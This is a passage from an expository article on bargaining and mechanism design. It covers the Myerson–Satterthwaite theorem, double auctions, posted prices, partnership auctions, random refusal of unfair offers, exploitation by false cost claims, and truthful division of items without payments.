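Neither constant can be negative, or a buyer with value 0 or a seller with value 1 would refuse to take part. Averaged over all values, each agent's expected gain must therefore be at least 1/6, for a total of at least 1/3. But the trades create only 1/6, so an outside party must supply at least another 1/6.

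The VCG mechanism costs exactly this much. It charges the buyer the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value. If the values are 0.3 and 0.8, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8 and the operator loses 0.5. The loss always equals the surplus, so it averages 1/6.

For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest sufficient subsidy is

∫ (1 − *F*ᴮ(*t*)) *F*ˢ(*t*) d*t*,

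where *F*ᴮ(*t*) and *F*ˢ(*t*) are the probabilities that the buyer's and the seller's values are below *t*, and the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. It is positive whenever the two ranges overlap.

### The best result without a subsidy

The same accounting shows how much surplus the agents can keep without outside money. Letting a buyer with value *b* trade more often raises the rent of every buyer with a higher value, because they could all claim to have value *b*. With uniform values, a trade between a seller with value *s* and a buyer with value *b* therefore requires an average rent of 1 − *b* for the buyer and *s* for the seller. The trade creates a surplus of *b* − *s*, which covers those rents only if the gap between the values is at least 1/2. Trades with larger gaps can make up for trades with smaller ones, so only the average gap over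 all completed trades must be at least 1/2. When the agents trade efficiently, that is, whenever *b* exceeds *s*, the average gap is only 1/3.

Giving up the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average gap with the least loss of surplus. If the agents trade whenever the gap is at least *c*, the average gap is *c* + (1 − *c*)/3, which reaches 1/2 at *c* = 1/4. The expected surplus is then 9/64, about 84% of the maximum of 1/6.

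A simple game achieves this. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed it in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The two agents submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Economists call this a double auction. Honesty isn't an equilibrium: against an honest seller, the buyer does best by offering two thirds of its value. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for uniform values,

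the seller asks (2/3)*s* + 1/4 and the buyer offers (2/3)*b* + 1/12.

The agents trade exactly when the buyer's value *b* exceeds the seller's value *s* by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with value 0.3 asks 0.45 and a buyer with value 0.6 offers 0.483, so they trade at about 0.467. If the seller's value is 0.4 instead, it asks 0.517, which is more than the buyer offers, and they lose a trade worth 0.2. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when the values are uniformly distributed, no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game without a subsidy has higher expected gains from trade.

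But the double auction has other equilibria. Suppose both sides treat 0.9 as the only possible price. Sellers with values below 0.9 ask 0.9 and the rest ask 1, while buyers with values above 0.9 offer 0.9 and the rest offer 0. No agent gains by being the only one to deviate, yet the expected surplus is just 0.045, or 27% of the maximum. The 84% figure depends on both agents knowing the distributions and expecting each other to use the two formulas above.

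The table compares the double auction with some alternatives for uniform values.

| Scheme | When the agents trade | Chance of trade | Expected surplus | Share of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG, with a subsidy of 1/6 | *b* is above *s* | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Double auction, equilibrium above | *b* − *s* is at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *s* is below 1/2 and *b* above it | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
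| Seller makes one final offer | *b* is at least (1 + *s*)/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Price drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 | The price falls between *s* and *b* | 1/6 | 1/12 | 50% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | *b* − *s* is at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

In every scheme in the table except VCG and the broker, the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by an average of exactly 1/2 when they trade. These schemes differ in surplus only because some result in more trades than others.

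Some agents can trade only through a platform that acts as a broker. If the buyer's value *b* and the seller's value *s* are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the broker earns most by offering the seller *b* − 1/2 and asking the buyer for *s* + 1/2. The broker then keeps half of the surplus from completed trades, an average of 1/24 per pair of agents, and blocks three quarters of the worthwhile trades.

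### Fixed and random prices

In the double auction's equilibrium, agents misreport their values. An equivalent mechanism makes honest reporting optimal, but only on average over the other agent's possible values. With a posted price, honesty is optimal whatever the other agent does. The operator announces a price, and the agents trade if both accept it. A false answer can only make an agent miss a trade that would benefit it or commit it to one that would harm it.

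Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only schemes with this property. The claim assumes budget balance, and that neither agent can lose by taking part, whatever the reports turn out to be. The argument for schemes without random draws is short:

1. Hold the buyer's report fixed. If two reports by the seller both led to a trade but at different prices, the seller would always give the one with the higher price. So the price cannot depend on the seller's report.
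2. By the same reasoning, it cannot depend on the buyer's report. Budget balance means that the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, so a single price applies to every trade.
3. A seller with a value below that price would copy any report that leads to a sale, and a buyer with a value above it would do likewise. The agents must therefore trade whenever both would gain at that price.

A scheme with random draws could in principle be more complicated than a posted price, and *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2016) gives one that looks quite different. The seller reports a value *s* and the buyer reports *b*. If *b* is higher, they trade at the midpoint with probability *b* − *s*. Suppose the seller's value is 0.2 and the buyer reports 0.8. If the seller reports honestly, it has a 60% chance of gaining 0.3, so its expected gain is 0.18. If it reports 0.4, it has a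 40% chance of gaining 0.4, so its expected gain is only 0.16.

For risk-neutral agents, this is equivalent to a random posted price. If the operator draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1, it falls between *s* and *b* with probability *b* − *s*, and its average in those cases is their midpoint. Čopič and Ponsatí prove that every truthful, budget-balanced and voluntary scheme gives risk-neutral agents the same payoffs as some random posted price. As in the computing-block example, drawing the price openly gives even risk-averse agents a reason to be truthful, and each agent reveals only whether its value is above or below the price. The midpoint version is truthful only in expectation.

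Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, prove that the result also holds for schemes without random draws when agents bargain over the quantities and prices of many goods. The result depends on exact budget balance. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found a scheme that sometimes leaves money with the operator and yields a higher expected surplus than any posted price.

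Posted prices also suit agents that don't reason their way to an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) considers traders who reason only a limited number of steps about each other's behavior. If the designer cannot observe how many steps each trader takes, only random posted prices give them an incentive to report their values truthfully.

### What a random price guarantees

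If the buyer's and seller's values are uniform on [0, 1], a random price is worse than a fixed price of 1/2. A random price has an advantage when the operator doesn't know the distributions. For example, if the seller's value is 0.6 and the buyer's is 0.9, they never trade at a price of 1/2, but they trade 30% of the time at a price drawn uniformly from [0, 1].

On average, a uniformly drawn price captures a share *b* − *s* of the available surplus and so loses (*b* − *s*)(1 − *b* + *s*), which is never more than 1/4. A fixed price of 1/2 can lose nearly 1/2, as when the seller's value is just above the price and the buyer's is 1, and any other fixed price can lose more. If efficient trade would yield an expected surplus of *G* over the distribution of values, the random price yields at least *G*² in expectation, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average.

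No distribution of prices can guarantee a fixed percentage of the surplus for every pair of values. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal slices, at least one slice has no more than a 1% chance of containing the price, so two agents whose values lie just inside its ends will almost never trade. They lose little, though, because their values differ by less than 0.01.

### Bounds for agents that know the distributions

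Computer scientists have asked how much of the full surplus a simple scheme guarantees for any distributions, provided the agents know them. In the scheme they have studied most, a coin flip decides which agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the uniform example, a seller that wins the toss asks (1 + *s*)/2, and a buyer that wins offers *b*/2.

According to *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025), Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved in 2022 that the coin flip always achieves at least 1/8.225 of the full surplus, or about 12%. Fei raised this lower bound to 1/3.147, about 32%, in the same year. The 2025 paper gives a simple geometric proof that the coin flip achieves at least 25%, then refines the proof to reach Fei's figure.

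*Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) credits Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer with examples in which the coin flip achieves less than half of the full surplus, so it cannot guarantee half. In October 2026, *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* used recursively constructed examples to lower the upper bound on the share it can guarantee.

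*Tighter Bounds* also reports a result by Liu, Qin, Ren and Wang that the best scheme of any kind that is truthful on average, voluntary and free of subsidy always achieves at least half of the full surplus. Agents that use the right rules for their distributions therefore lose at most half of the surplus to private information.

The coin flip in turn achieves at least half of what the best scheme does. To see why, subtract the buyer's information rent from its value to get its virtual value, φ(*b*) = *b* − (1 − *F*ᴮ(*b*))/*f*ᴮ(*b*), where *f* is the density. Add the seller's rent to its value to get its virtual cost, ψ(*s*) = *s* + *F*ˢ(*s*)/*f*ˢ(*s*). In any feasible scheme, φ(*b*) − ψ(*s*) must be at least zero on average over completed trades, which for uniform values is the condition that the gap must average 1/2. Adding this amount to the scheme's surplus can only increase it, so over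 completed trades

total of (*b* − *s*) ≤ total of (φ(*b*) − *s*) + total of (*b* − ψ(*s*)).

The first total on the right is at most the profit the seller would make from its best offers, and the second is at most the profit the buyer would make from its best offers. A proposer's profit is only part of the surplus its offers create, so the best scheme yields at most the surplus from the seller's offers plus the surplus from the buyer's offers. The coin flip yields half of that sum.

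But the proposer has to know the distribution of the other agent's values to choose a good offer. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (2025) studies the case where only samples from the distributions are available.

### Shared ownership

The theorem assumes that one agent owns the whole item. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) studied the case where the agents own it jointly and one of them is to buy the others out. Their model draws each partner's value independently from the same distribution. They found that equal shares always allow efficient trade without a subsidy and that sole ownership never does.

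The earlier proof needs only a small change. Suppose two agents own shares *r* and 1 − *r* and have uniform values. In an efficient scheme, an agent with value *v* ends up with the whole item with probability *v*. Taking part instead of keeping share *r* is therefore worth least to an agent whose value is exactly *r*, because it expects to buy as much as it sells. An agent in that position has no reason to shade its report in either direction. The gain rises on both sides of this point, and the rents of the two agents together average

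(*r*³ + (1 − *r*)³)/3.

The available surplus is 1/6 however the agents divide the ownership. The rents are 1/3 with a sole owner, as before, but only 1/12 with equal shares, so half of the surplus is left over. The surplus covers the rents as long as neither agent owns more than 79% of the item.

With equal shares, a sealed-bid auction is enough. The higher bidder buys the other agent's half at a price per unit midway between the two bids. With uniform values, each agent in equilibrium bids 1/6 plus two thirds of its value (Loertscher and Marx, 2024, *Bargaining among partners*). If the values are 0.9 and 0.6, the bids are 0.767 and 0.567, and the higher bidder pays 0.333 for the other half. The buyer gains 0.117 and the seller gains 0.033.

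However, an agent that agrees to the auction because it expects to gain can still lose. If the values are 0.95 and 0.9, the agent with 0.9 receives 0.392 for a half that was worth 0.45 to it. The outcome depends on that agent being unable to back out.

Cramton and colleagues show that when two owners' values are uniformly distributed, auctions of this kind work only if neither owner holds more than 57.7%. Raising that limit to 79% requires paying the larger owner before the bidding, and the operator must know the distribution of values to calculate the payments. With 20 owners, the limit is 5.54% without such payments and 82% with them.

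Cramton and colleagues' result is also a reason not to allocate by lottery, because a lottery creates a sole owner, who then cannot resell efficiently. The US Federal Communications Commission had proposed to allocate mobile telephone licences by drawing lots among the applicants. Cramton and colleagues suggest that the applicants would do better to collect the licence as equal partners and auction it among themselves.

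A common clause in partnership agreements lets one owner name a price and the other choose whether to buy or sell at it. This is less efficient than the auction. By Loertscher and Marx's formula, an owner with a half share and a value of 0.9 names a price of 0.7. If the other owner's value is 0.8, that owner buys, and the item goes to the owner that values it less.

### Value ranges that do not overlap

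If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, any fixed price between the two produces a trade. If the ranges overlap slightly, a fixed price can still keep most of the surplus. For example, when the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's is uniform between 0.9 and 1.9, a price of 0.95 keeps about 95% of it.

A gap between the buyer's and seller's ranges of values doesn't always ensure efficient trade if one agent controls the price. Suppose the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 1.5 and 2.5, and a seller with value 0.9 makes the only offer. The seller does best by asking 1.7, which a fifth of buyers refuse, although all of them value the item more than the seller does. Loertscher and Marx prove that trade is efficient regardless of who has the bargaining power once the gap is large enough. In this uniform case, the buyer's lowest value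 must be at least 2.

### Correlated values

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that an auction can eliminate information rents when the agents' private information is correlated. Each agent can infer something about the other's value from its own, and a mechanism can use this to make lying costly.

In Myerson's example, the seller's value is 0 or 80 and the buyer's is 20 or 100. Efficient trade without a subsidy was impossible when the values were independent and equally likely. Now suppose the values tend to be high or low together, so that a seller with value 0 sees only a 40% chance that the buyer's value is 100, while a seller with value 80 sees a 60% chance. The buyer's beliefs are symmetric. The price is 20 if the reports are 0 and 20, 80 if they are 80 and 100, and 50 if they are 0 and 100. An honest seller with value 0 expects 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32. If it claims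 80, it sells only to a buyer with value 100 and expects 0.4 × 80 = 32, so it gains nothing by lying, and all worthwhile trades go ahead.

When the correlation is weaker, the agents need side bets. If the two probabilities are 45% and 55%, then at the same prices a seller with value 0 expects 33.5 from reporting honestly and 36 from lying. An added rule can remove this gain by requiring a seller who reports 80 to bet with a banker on the buyer's report. The seller receives 11.25 if the buyer reports 100 and pays 13.75 if the buyer reports 20. This bet is fair for a seller with value 80. A lying seller has a lower chance of winning it and expects to lose 2.5, which cancels the gain from lying. The buyer faces a similar bet. The banker breaks even only on average, so the scheme no longer balances the budget in each trade.

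The general condition is that no type's beliefs about the other agent are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Otherwise, a bet that is fair to every honest type cannot single out the liar. In 1992, Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the approach to values that vary continuously and analyzed bargaining between two agents.

The bets grow quickly as the correlation weakens. At 49% and 51%, the seller in the example has to stake about 115 to win about 110, even though the item is worth at most 100. An agent with a spending limit could not take part, and a cautious agent would not want to. The operator also has to know exactly what each type believes, since a small error would make the bet unfair to honest agents.

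### More traders, subsidies and early commitment

Competition reduces the problem because an agent in a large market rarely affects its own price. If three buyers have values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and three sellers have values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, two trades are worthwhile. In McAfee's 1992 double auction, the operator sets the price from the first pair that should not trade, here (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55. The two best buyers and the two best sellers all accept that price, and none of them could have got a better one by misreporting its value. If anyone who should trade would reject the price, the operator cancels the least valuable trade and uses that pair's values to set the prices for the rest. The method fails with one buyer and one seller because there is no other pair to set the price.

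According to Cramton and colleagues, Gresik and Satterthwaite calculated that, with uniformly distributed values and six traders on each side, the best scheme achieves 99.31% of the full surplus. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* surveys many later papers confirming that the lost surplus vanishes as markets grow. According to the same paper, even a single seller can sometimes trade efficiently with several buyers whose values follow different distributions from its own.

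An outside subsidy can always make trade between two agents efficient, but the gain is small relative to the payment. With uniform values, the sponsor would pay 1/6 on average to raise the surplus from 9/64 to 1/6, an improvement of about 0.026.

The agents can also pay for the subsidy themselves if they sign up before they learn their values. Each then expects to gain 1/6 from the VCG mechanism, so the operator can charge each a non-refundable fee of 1/12, which covers the deficit and still leaves both better off on average. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to agents that already know their values when they decide whether to join. Principals who expect their agents to trade many times could make this agreement in advance. The agreement would have to be binding, because a seller that later finds its value is close to 1 would prefer to leave and keep its 1/12.

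### Bargaining power

Myerson and Satterthwaite's best scheme gives equal weight to the two agents' gains. Loertscher and Marx allow unequal weights, which they interpret as bargaining power, and combine them with any division of ownership. They find that when the value ranges overlap, efficiency requires equal bargaining power but not equal ownership.

If the seller owns the whole item and has all the bargaining power, its best scheme is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With uniform values, the seller's expected gain rises from 0.070 in the double auction to 0.083, while the buyer's falls from 0.070 to 0.042. Their combined gain falls by about 11%.

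The model also lets a platform detect inefficiency by checking whether any negotiations between part-owners of an item end without a trade. Two part-owners almost never value the item exactly the same, so one should always buy the other out, and they lose surplus when neither does.

### Offers that are themselves mechanisms

Real negotiators can propose a price, but they can also propose a procedure, such as a menu of deals, arbitration, or having one side divide and the other choose. *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2024) studies two agents who can offer any mechanism for allocating an item that neither owns at the start. Each agent has one of two possible values for the item. In each round, a random draw selects one agent to make an offer. If the other accepts, the mechanism runs and the bargaining ends. Otherwise, they continue after a delay that lowers their payoffs.

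Bargaining models usually have many equilibria when both agents have private information and can offer only prices. An agent may avoid an unusual offer because the other might infer something unfavourable about its value and bargain harder. Different assumptions about these inferences support different outcomes. Letting agents offer mechanisms removes most of this indeterminacy. Pęski shows that any agent whose expected payoff is too low can wait for its turn and propose a mechanism that the other will accept no matter what it infers from the offer.

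This sets a minimum for each agent's payoff, equal to its chance of being the proposer times what it would get if it owned the item and could make one final offer. Suppose the item is worth 4 to one agent, and 3 or 10 to its opponent with equal probability. As owner, the first agent would ask for 10, sell half the time and otherwise keep the item, for an average payoff of 7. If both agents are equally likely to propose, the first agent's minimum is 3.5.

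The two floors usually leave some surplus unassigned. A later version, *Bargaining with Mechanisms and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Pęski, 2024), shows that this remainder is at most 6.25% of the highest possible value. As the loss from delay becomes small, the whole remainder goes to the agent whose lower possible value is smaller, and the expected payoffs are almost always unique. The outcome still isn't always efficient, because the item sometimes goes to the agent that values it less. The proofs cover only two possible values per agent and assume that a mechanism binds both agents once they accept it.

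## Refusing unfair offers at random

Two agents often meet with no mechanism in place and nobody to impose one. They can still bargain, but they may sincerely disagree about what split is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) gives a small example. Alice and Bob must settle on one of two plans and get nothing if they choose differently. The first plan pays Alice 4 and Bob 1, and the second pays each of them 2. The first has the higher total, and the second gives more to the worse-off agent. A coin flip between the plans maximises the product of the two agents' expected gains, a criterion that John Nash proposed in 1950. A principal could defend any of these answers, so two companies that train their agents separately may build in different answers.

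Stastny and colleagues tested this with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In games like Alice and Bob's, their cooperation fell slightly if both followed the same standard of fairness and steeply if they followed different ones.

### Accepting with a chosen probability

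In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $10, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 fair. If it accepts every offer, a proposer that knows this will offer $1. If it refuses everything below $5, it gets nothing from a proposer that honestly believes the fair amount is $4.99. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* suggests accepting an offer *q* below $5 with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01. Without the exponent, the proposer would average exactly $5 from any such offer. The exponent lowers that average slightly as the offer gets worse, so the proposer does best by offering $5.

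The table compares this rule with the behaviour of people in one of the experiments that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Accepted under the rule | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Accepted by people | Proposer's average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
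| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

People refuse low offers far more often than the rule requires. Yudkowsky points out that this may be sensible in a mixed population. If a responder accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, a proposer who offers $3 earns $4.90 on average. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts them 90% of the time, a proposer that can't tell the two kinds apart earns more by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5.

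The same method works for other deals. Suppose a fair deal would give each side $10, but the proposer offers the responder $4 and keeps $15. The responder should accept with a probability just under 10/15, or two thirds, so that the proposer expects slightly less than the $10 it would get from a fair offer. The responder then averages about $2.67. Always accepting would bring it $4 this time, but every proposer that knew this would make the same offer. Always refusing would deter greedy proposers just as well, but the two sides would lose the whole $19 whenever a proposer made the offer anyway, by mistake or because it had a different idea of fairness. Under the random rule, they keep an average of about $12.67 between them. Yudkowsky explains that the rule is meant to limit the losses from honest disagreement rather than to punish greed, in a reply quoted in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*,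 a post from around the 2024 US election.

More generally, let *F* be the proposer's payoff from a fair deal, *U* its payoff from the deal on offer and *D* its payoff if there is no deal. The responder should accept with a probability just under

(*F* − *D*)/(*U* − *D*).

If the proposer in the last example could get $6 elsewhere, the limit drops from 67% to 44%, because a refusal hurts it less. If failing to agree would hurt the proposer badly, as when it leads to a fight, occasional refusals are enough. The forum post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives an example in which the fair payoff is 2, a successful threat brings 5, and each side loses 100 in a clash. The threat is unprofitable even if the target gives in 97% of the time.

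### The cost of sincere disagreement

Suppose the surplus is $20 and the responder thinks an equal split is fair, but the proposer sincerely believes that it deserves $12. The proposer offers $8, and the responder accepts just under 83.3% of the time. On average, the proposer gets about $10 and the responder about $6.67, so the disagreement costs them about $3.33 in total. If the proposer believed that it deserved $10.10, the cost would be only about 20 cents.

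The loss is larger if each agent believes that it deserves $12. The responder thinks $8 is fair for the proposer and accepts two thirds of the time, so the agents lose $6.67 on average. They could do better with a lottery that picks the proposer's split with probability 40%, the responder's with probability 40%, and no deal otherwise. Each then averages $8, the amount the other thinks it deserves, and together they lose only $4 on average. With a lottery of this kind, the average loss always equals the amount by which the two claims exceed the surplus.

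Under this lottery, an agent's claim determines only the other agent's payoff, so an agent neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that formalises an earlier version of Yudkowsky's idea, shows how to add a penalty that deters exaggeration. Each agent specifies the set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, and the agents choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in both sets. In one example, full cooperation would give each agent 1, but each believes that it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each agent therefore caps the other's payoff at 0.8 and lowers that cap by 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, compared with 0.8 without the penalty.

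The post proves that the sets overlap if they meet a continuity condition and each agent has some response it considers unexploited, whatever the others do. It takes the agents' ideas of fairness as given.

Stastny and colleagues tried a different remedy, in which an agent accepts several standards of fairness. It switches among them at random when its partner seems to be following another standard, and punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Coordination then failed only when the two agents had no accepted standard in common. But a flexible agent that meets a rigid one always ends up following the rigid agent's standard.

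Random refusal can remove the advantage of being rigid, but the agent who refuses also loses by it. Suppose Alice thinks the plan that gives her 4 and Bob 1 is fair, and Bob insists on the equal plan, which gives them 2 each. If she goes along with him just under half the time, he averages just under 1 and gains nothing by insisting. She also averages just under 1, although she would have got 2 by giving in.

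### Repeated offers and commitment

The rule works only if a refusal ends the negotiation. Otherwise, a proposer in the $10 game can first demand $9, which the responder accepts about five times in nine, and offer an equal split if that fails. The proposer then averages $7.22 and the responder $2.78. The responder could ignore all later offers, but it would then also turn away a proposer that had discovered its own outside option was worse than it thought. The discussion of *How to give in to threats* suggests that the responder could instead reject every early offer, haggle until the proposer will go no further, and apply the rule only to the final offer, though it would have to recognise which offer is final.

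The proposer also has to believe that the responder will refuse when the draw requires it. After the draw, the responder still does better by accepting $4 than by getting nothing, and a proposer that expects it to give in will keep making low offers. Programs could in principle solve this by showing each other their code and using a random draw that both can check.

However, a proposer can commit itself just as easily, for instance by running a program that offers $1 whatever the responder does. Under the responder's rule, such a program still earns less than $5 on average. Yudkowsky suggests a matching rule for proposers, who would offer $9 at most 55% of the time to a responder that accepts nothing less. One critic objects that each agent has the same reason to ignore the other's policy and wait for the other to adapt, and if both wait, they get nothing. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody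 has derived his rule from first principles, so the case for it rests on its good properties once agents adopt it.

### Lying about costs

The rule also requires the responder to know what the proposer would really gain, and often it has only the proposer's word. Suppose a job is worth $20 to the responder and costs the proposer nothing. An equal split means a price of $10. If the proposer claims that the job costs it $5, the surplus appears to be $15, and an equal split sets the price at $12.50. The proposer really gains $12.50, but the responder thinks that both sides gain $7.50 and considers the offer fair.

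Larger lies bring larger gains. Claiming a cost of $18 would raise the price to $19. Stuart Armstrong shows in *Lying in negotiations: a maximally bad problem* that this weakness is general. Suppose two agents have agreed on a bargaining solution, which is a method for turning their stated utilities into a deal. A liar who knows the other agent's utilities can then obtain any outcome the method would choose between that agent and some possible partner, by claiming that partner's utilities. Armstrong's earlier post, *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), concludes that liars can also exploit methods in which an outsider fixes what happens if there is no deal.

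Some methods do discourage lying. For example, if a coin flip decides which agent chooses the outcome, the winner does best by choosing what it really wants. But this can lose much of the gain from a deal. If Alice values one item at 8 and another at 2, and Bob values them the other way round, the winner takes both items, so each agent gets 5 on average. If each agent got its preferred item instead, both would get 8.

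Random refusal can also deter false claims about costs. Suppose the responder accepts claims of a $5 cost only 80% of the time. A proposer without the cost then averages 0.8 × $12.50 = $10 by lying, the same as it would get by being honest. A proposer that really has the cost still prefers to claim it, because it averages 0.8 × $7.50 = $6 that way and keeps only $5 if it hides the cost and accepts $10. But one in five of its deals fails, so the two agents together lose an average of $3.

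The 80% figure works only if the cost must be either $0 or $5. If the responder applies the same reasoning to every claimed cost *c*, it accepts with probability 20/(20 + *c*), which leaves a proposer without costs indifferent between honesty and any lie. A proposer with a real cost of $5, however, can then raise its average from $6 to $6.67 by claiming $10, because a refusal costs it less than it would cost a proposer without costs. To keep every proposer honest, the chance of acceptance has to fall faster:

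chance of acceptance = 1 − *c*/20.

A proposer with true cost *c* that claims *c*′ then earns (20 − *c*′)(20 + *c*′ − 2*c*)/40 on average, which is highest when it claims its true cost. If that cost is $5 and the proposer claims it truthfully, the responder accepts 75% of the time and the proposer earns $5.63 on average. Čopič and Ponsatí showed that this midpoint scheme is equivalent to a random posted price.

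When costs are small, using random refusal to take them into account is expensive. The responder could instead ignore all claims and pay $10 every time. If the real cost were $5, every deal would go through, and the proposer would gain $5 and the responder $10. The 80% rule gives the proposer $1 more than this and the responder $4 less. It has an advantage only when the cost is above $10. If the job costs $12, the proposer would refuse the fixed price, but the formula above still produces a deal 40% of the time.

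### Checking, capping and fixing the rule

A responder can limit false claims by allowing only for costs it can observe, such as the published price of computing time. This assumes observable costs make up most of the total. A proposer with large hidden costs will get too little or walk away.

Armstrong suggests examining the other agent's code, history and reactions. That could reveal more about a program than about a person, but the program's preferences may misrepresent its principal's. For example, a principal could build an agent that treats every job as costing $5 more than it does. The responder therefore needs to find out what the principal wants, which the agent's code may not show.

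If the responder can't determine the proposer's gain, it may still be able to set an upper limit. Suppose a deal would give the responder $4, when a fair one would give each side $10. If the responder is sure that the proposer would gain at most $18, it can accept with a probability just under 10/18, or 56%, so that the proposer expects to gain less than the $10 it would get from a fair deal. This assumes that the limit is correct and that the responder knows the proposer's gain from a fair deal. If the limit is too high, the responder will refuse more often than necessary. For example, if the proposer would really gain $12, the responder could safely have accepted 83% of the time. *How to give in to threats* recommends that an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs refuse to give in to a threat.

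The responder also has to choose its acceptance probabilities before it hears any claims. Once it hears and believes a claimed cost of $5, it would rather take a certain $7.50 than run a 25% risk of getting nothing. Fixing the rule in advance assumes that the responder can bind itself, that the proposer knows it has, and that a rejected proposer can't come back under another name.

Armstrong also suggests that agents hide their own utilities. A liar has full control only if it knows what the other side would accept. If the job might be worth only $15 to the responder, a proposer that claims a cost of $16 risks ending the negotiation. But when both sides hide their values, under the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, some worthwhile deals will fail unless somebody pays a subsidy.

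## Dividing items without payments

Subsidies, posted prices and side bets all need money, and some agents have none to spend. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) gives the example of programs that represent teams inside one internet company and compete for its computing resources. A mechanism for such agents can only decide who gets what. An agent can claim to value an item at 1,000 without having to pay anything, so the mechanism has to use either each agent's ranking of the items or each value as a fraction of that agent's total.

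Suppose Ann and Bob must divide three items, x, y and z, and each values a bundle at the sum of its items' values (additive values).

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The obvious method is to take turns. If Ann goes first and both are honest, she takes x, Bob takes y, and she gets z. Her items are worth 6 to her, and his is worth 5 to him. But if Ann knows Bob's values, she can take y first. Bob has little use for x, so he takes z and leaves x for Ann. She now gets 9 and he gets 4.

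### Truthful rules without chance

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that use no money or random draws, can produce at least three outcomes, and let agents rank those outcomes in any order. Such a rule is truthful only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always selects the same agent's favourite outcome. Allan Gibbard proved the theorem in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975.

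The theorem doesn't cover Ann and Bob, because their preferences are restricted. Each cares only about its own items, and more items are never worse. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017), in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, worked out every truthful rule without random draws that hands out all the items to two agents with additive values. These rules combine two procedures:

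- **Picking.** An agent chooses its best bundle from a fixed menu, and the other agent gets the rest. For example, Ann picks one item and Bob gets the other two. She takes x, so she has 5 and he has 9.
- **Exchange.** Each agent starts with fixed items, and they swap fixed bundles if both want to. For example, Ann starts with z and Bob with x and y, and they may swap z for x. Both agree, so the result is the same.

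A rule can also split the items into groups and use a different procedure for each. Taking turns doesn't work this way, because what Ann can pick on her second turn depends on how Bob responds to her first pick.

With two agents and three items, letting one agent pick an item and giving the remaining two to the other is always envy-free up to one item. With four items, the operator can guarantee this by splitting them into two pairs and letting each agent pick an item from a different pair, with the other agent getting the item left over. With five or more, Amanatidis and colleagues show that no truthful rule without random draws can guarantee this, even for two agents.

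The proof starts from the fact that, under a truthful rule, each item has an agent that can secure it by reporting a high enough value. If Ann can secure two items together, she will do so when both agents want those two and hardly anything else. Bob then envies her even after one of the two is removed. This leaves only rules in which each agent picks one item from its own list and the other agent gets the rest of that list. With five items, one list has at least three. Suppose Ann picks from three items and Bob from two, and Ann values four of the items at 1 each, including the one Bob picks, and the fifth at 0. She gets one item worth 1 and Bob gets three, so she envies him even after one of his is removed.

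Another fairness standard is the maximin share, the value an agent could guarantee itself by dividing the items into as many bundles as there are agents and receiving the worst bundle. Ann's maximin share is 5, because she can separate x from y and z. Bob's is also 5. According to Amanatidis and colleagues, when two agents divide *m* items, the most that a truthful rule without random draws can guarantee each is 1/⌊*m*/2⌋ of this share, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is the full share with three items, a fifth with ten and a fiftieth with a hundred.

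If the rule must also be efficient, and every item has some value to both agents, only three kinds of rule remain. In the first, one agent takes everything. In the second, one agent picks all the items but one. In the third, one agent starts with a single item and the other with the rest, and they swap if both prefer to.

### Random dictators and random order

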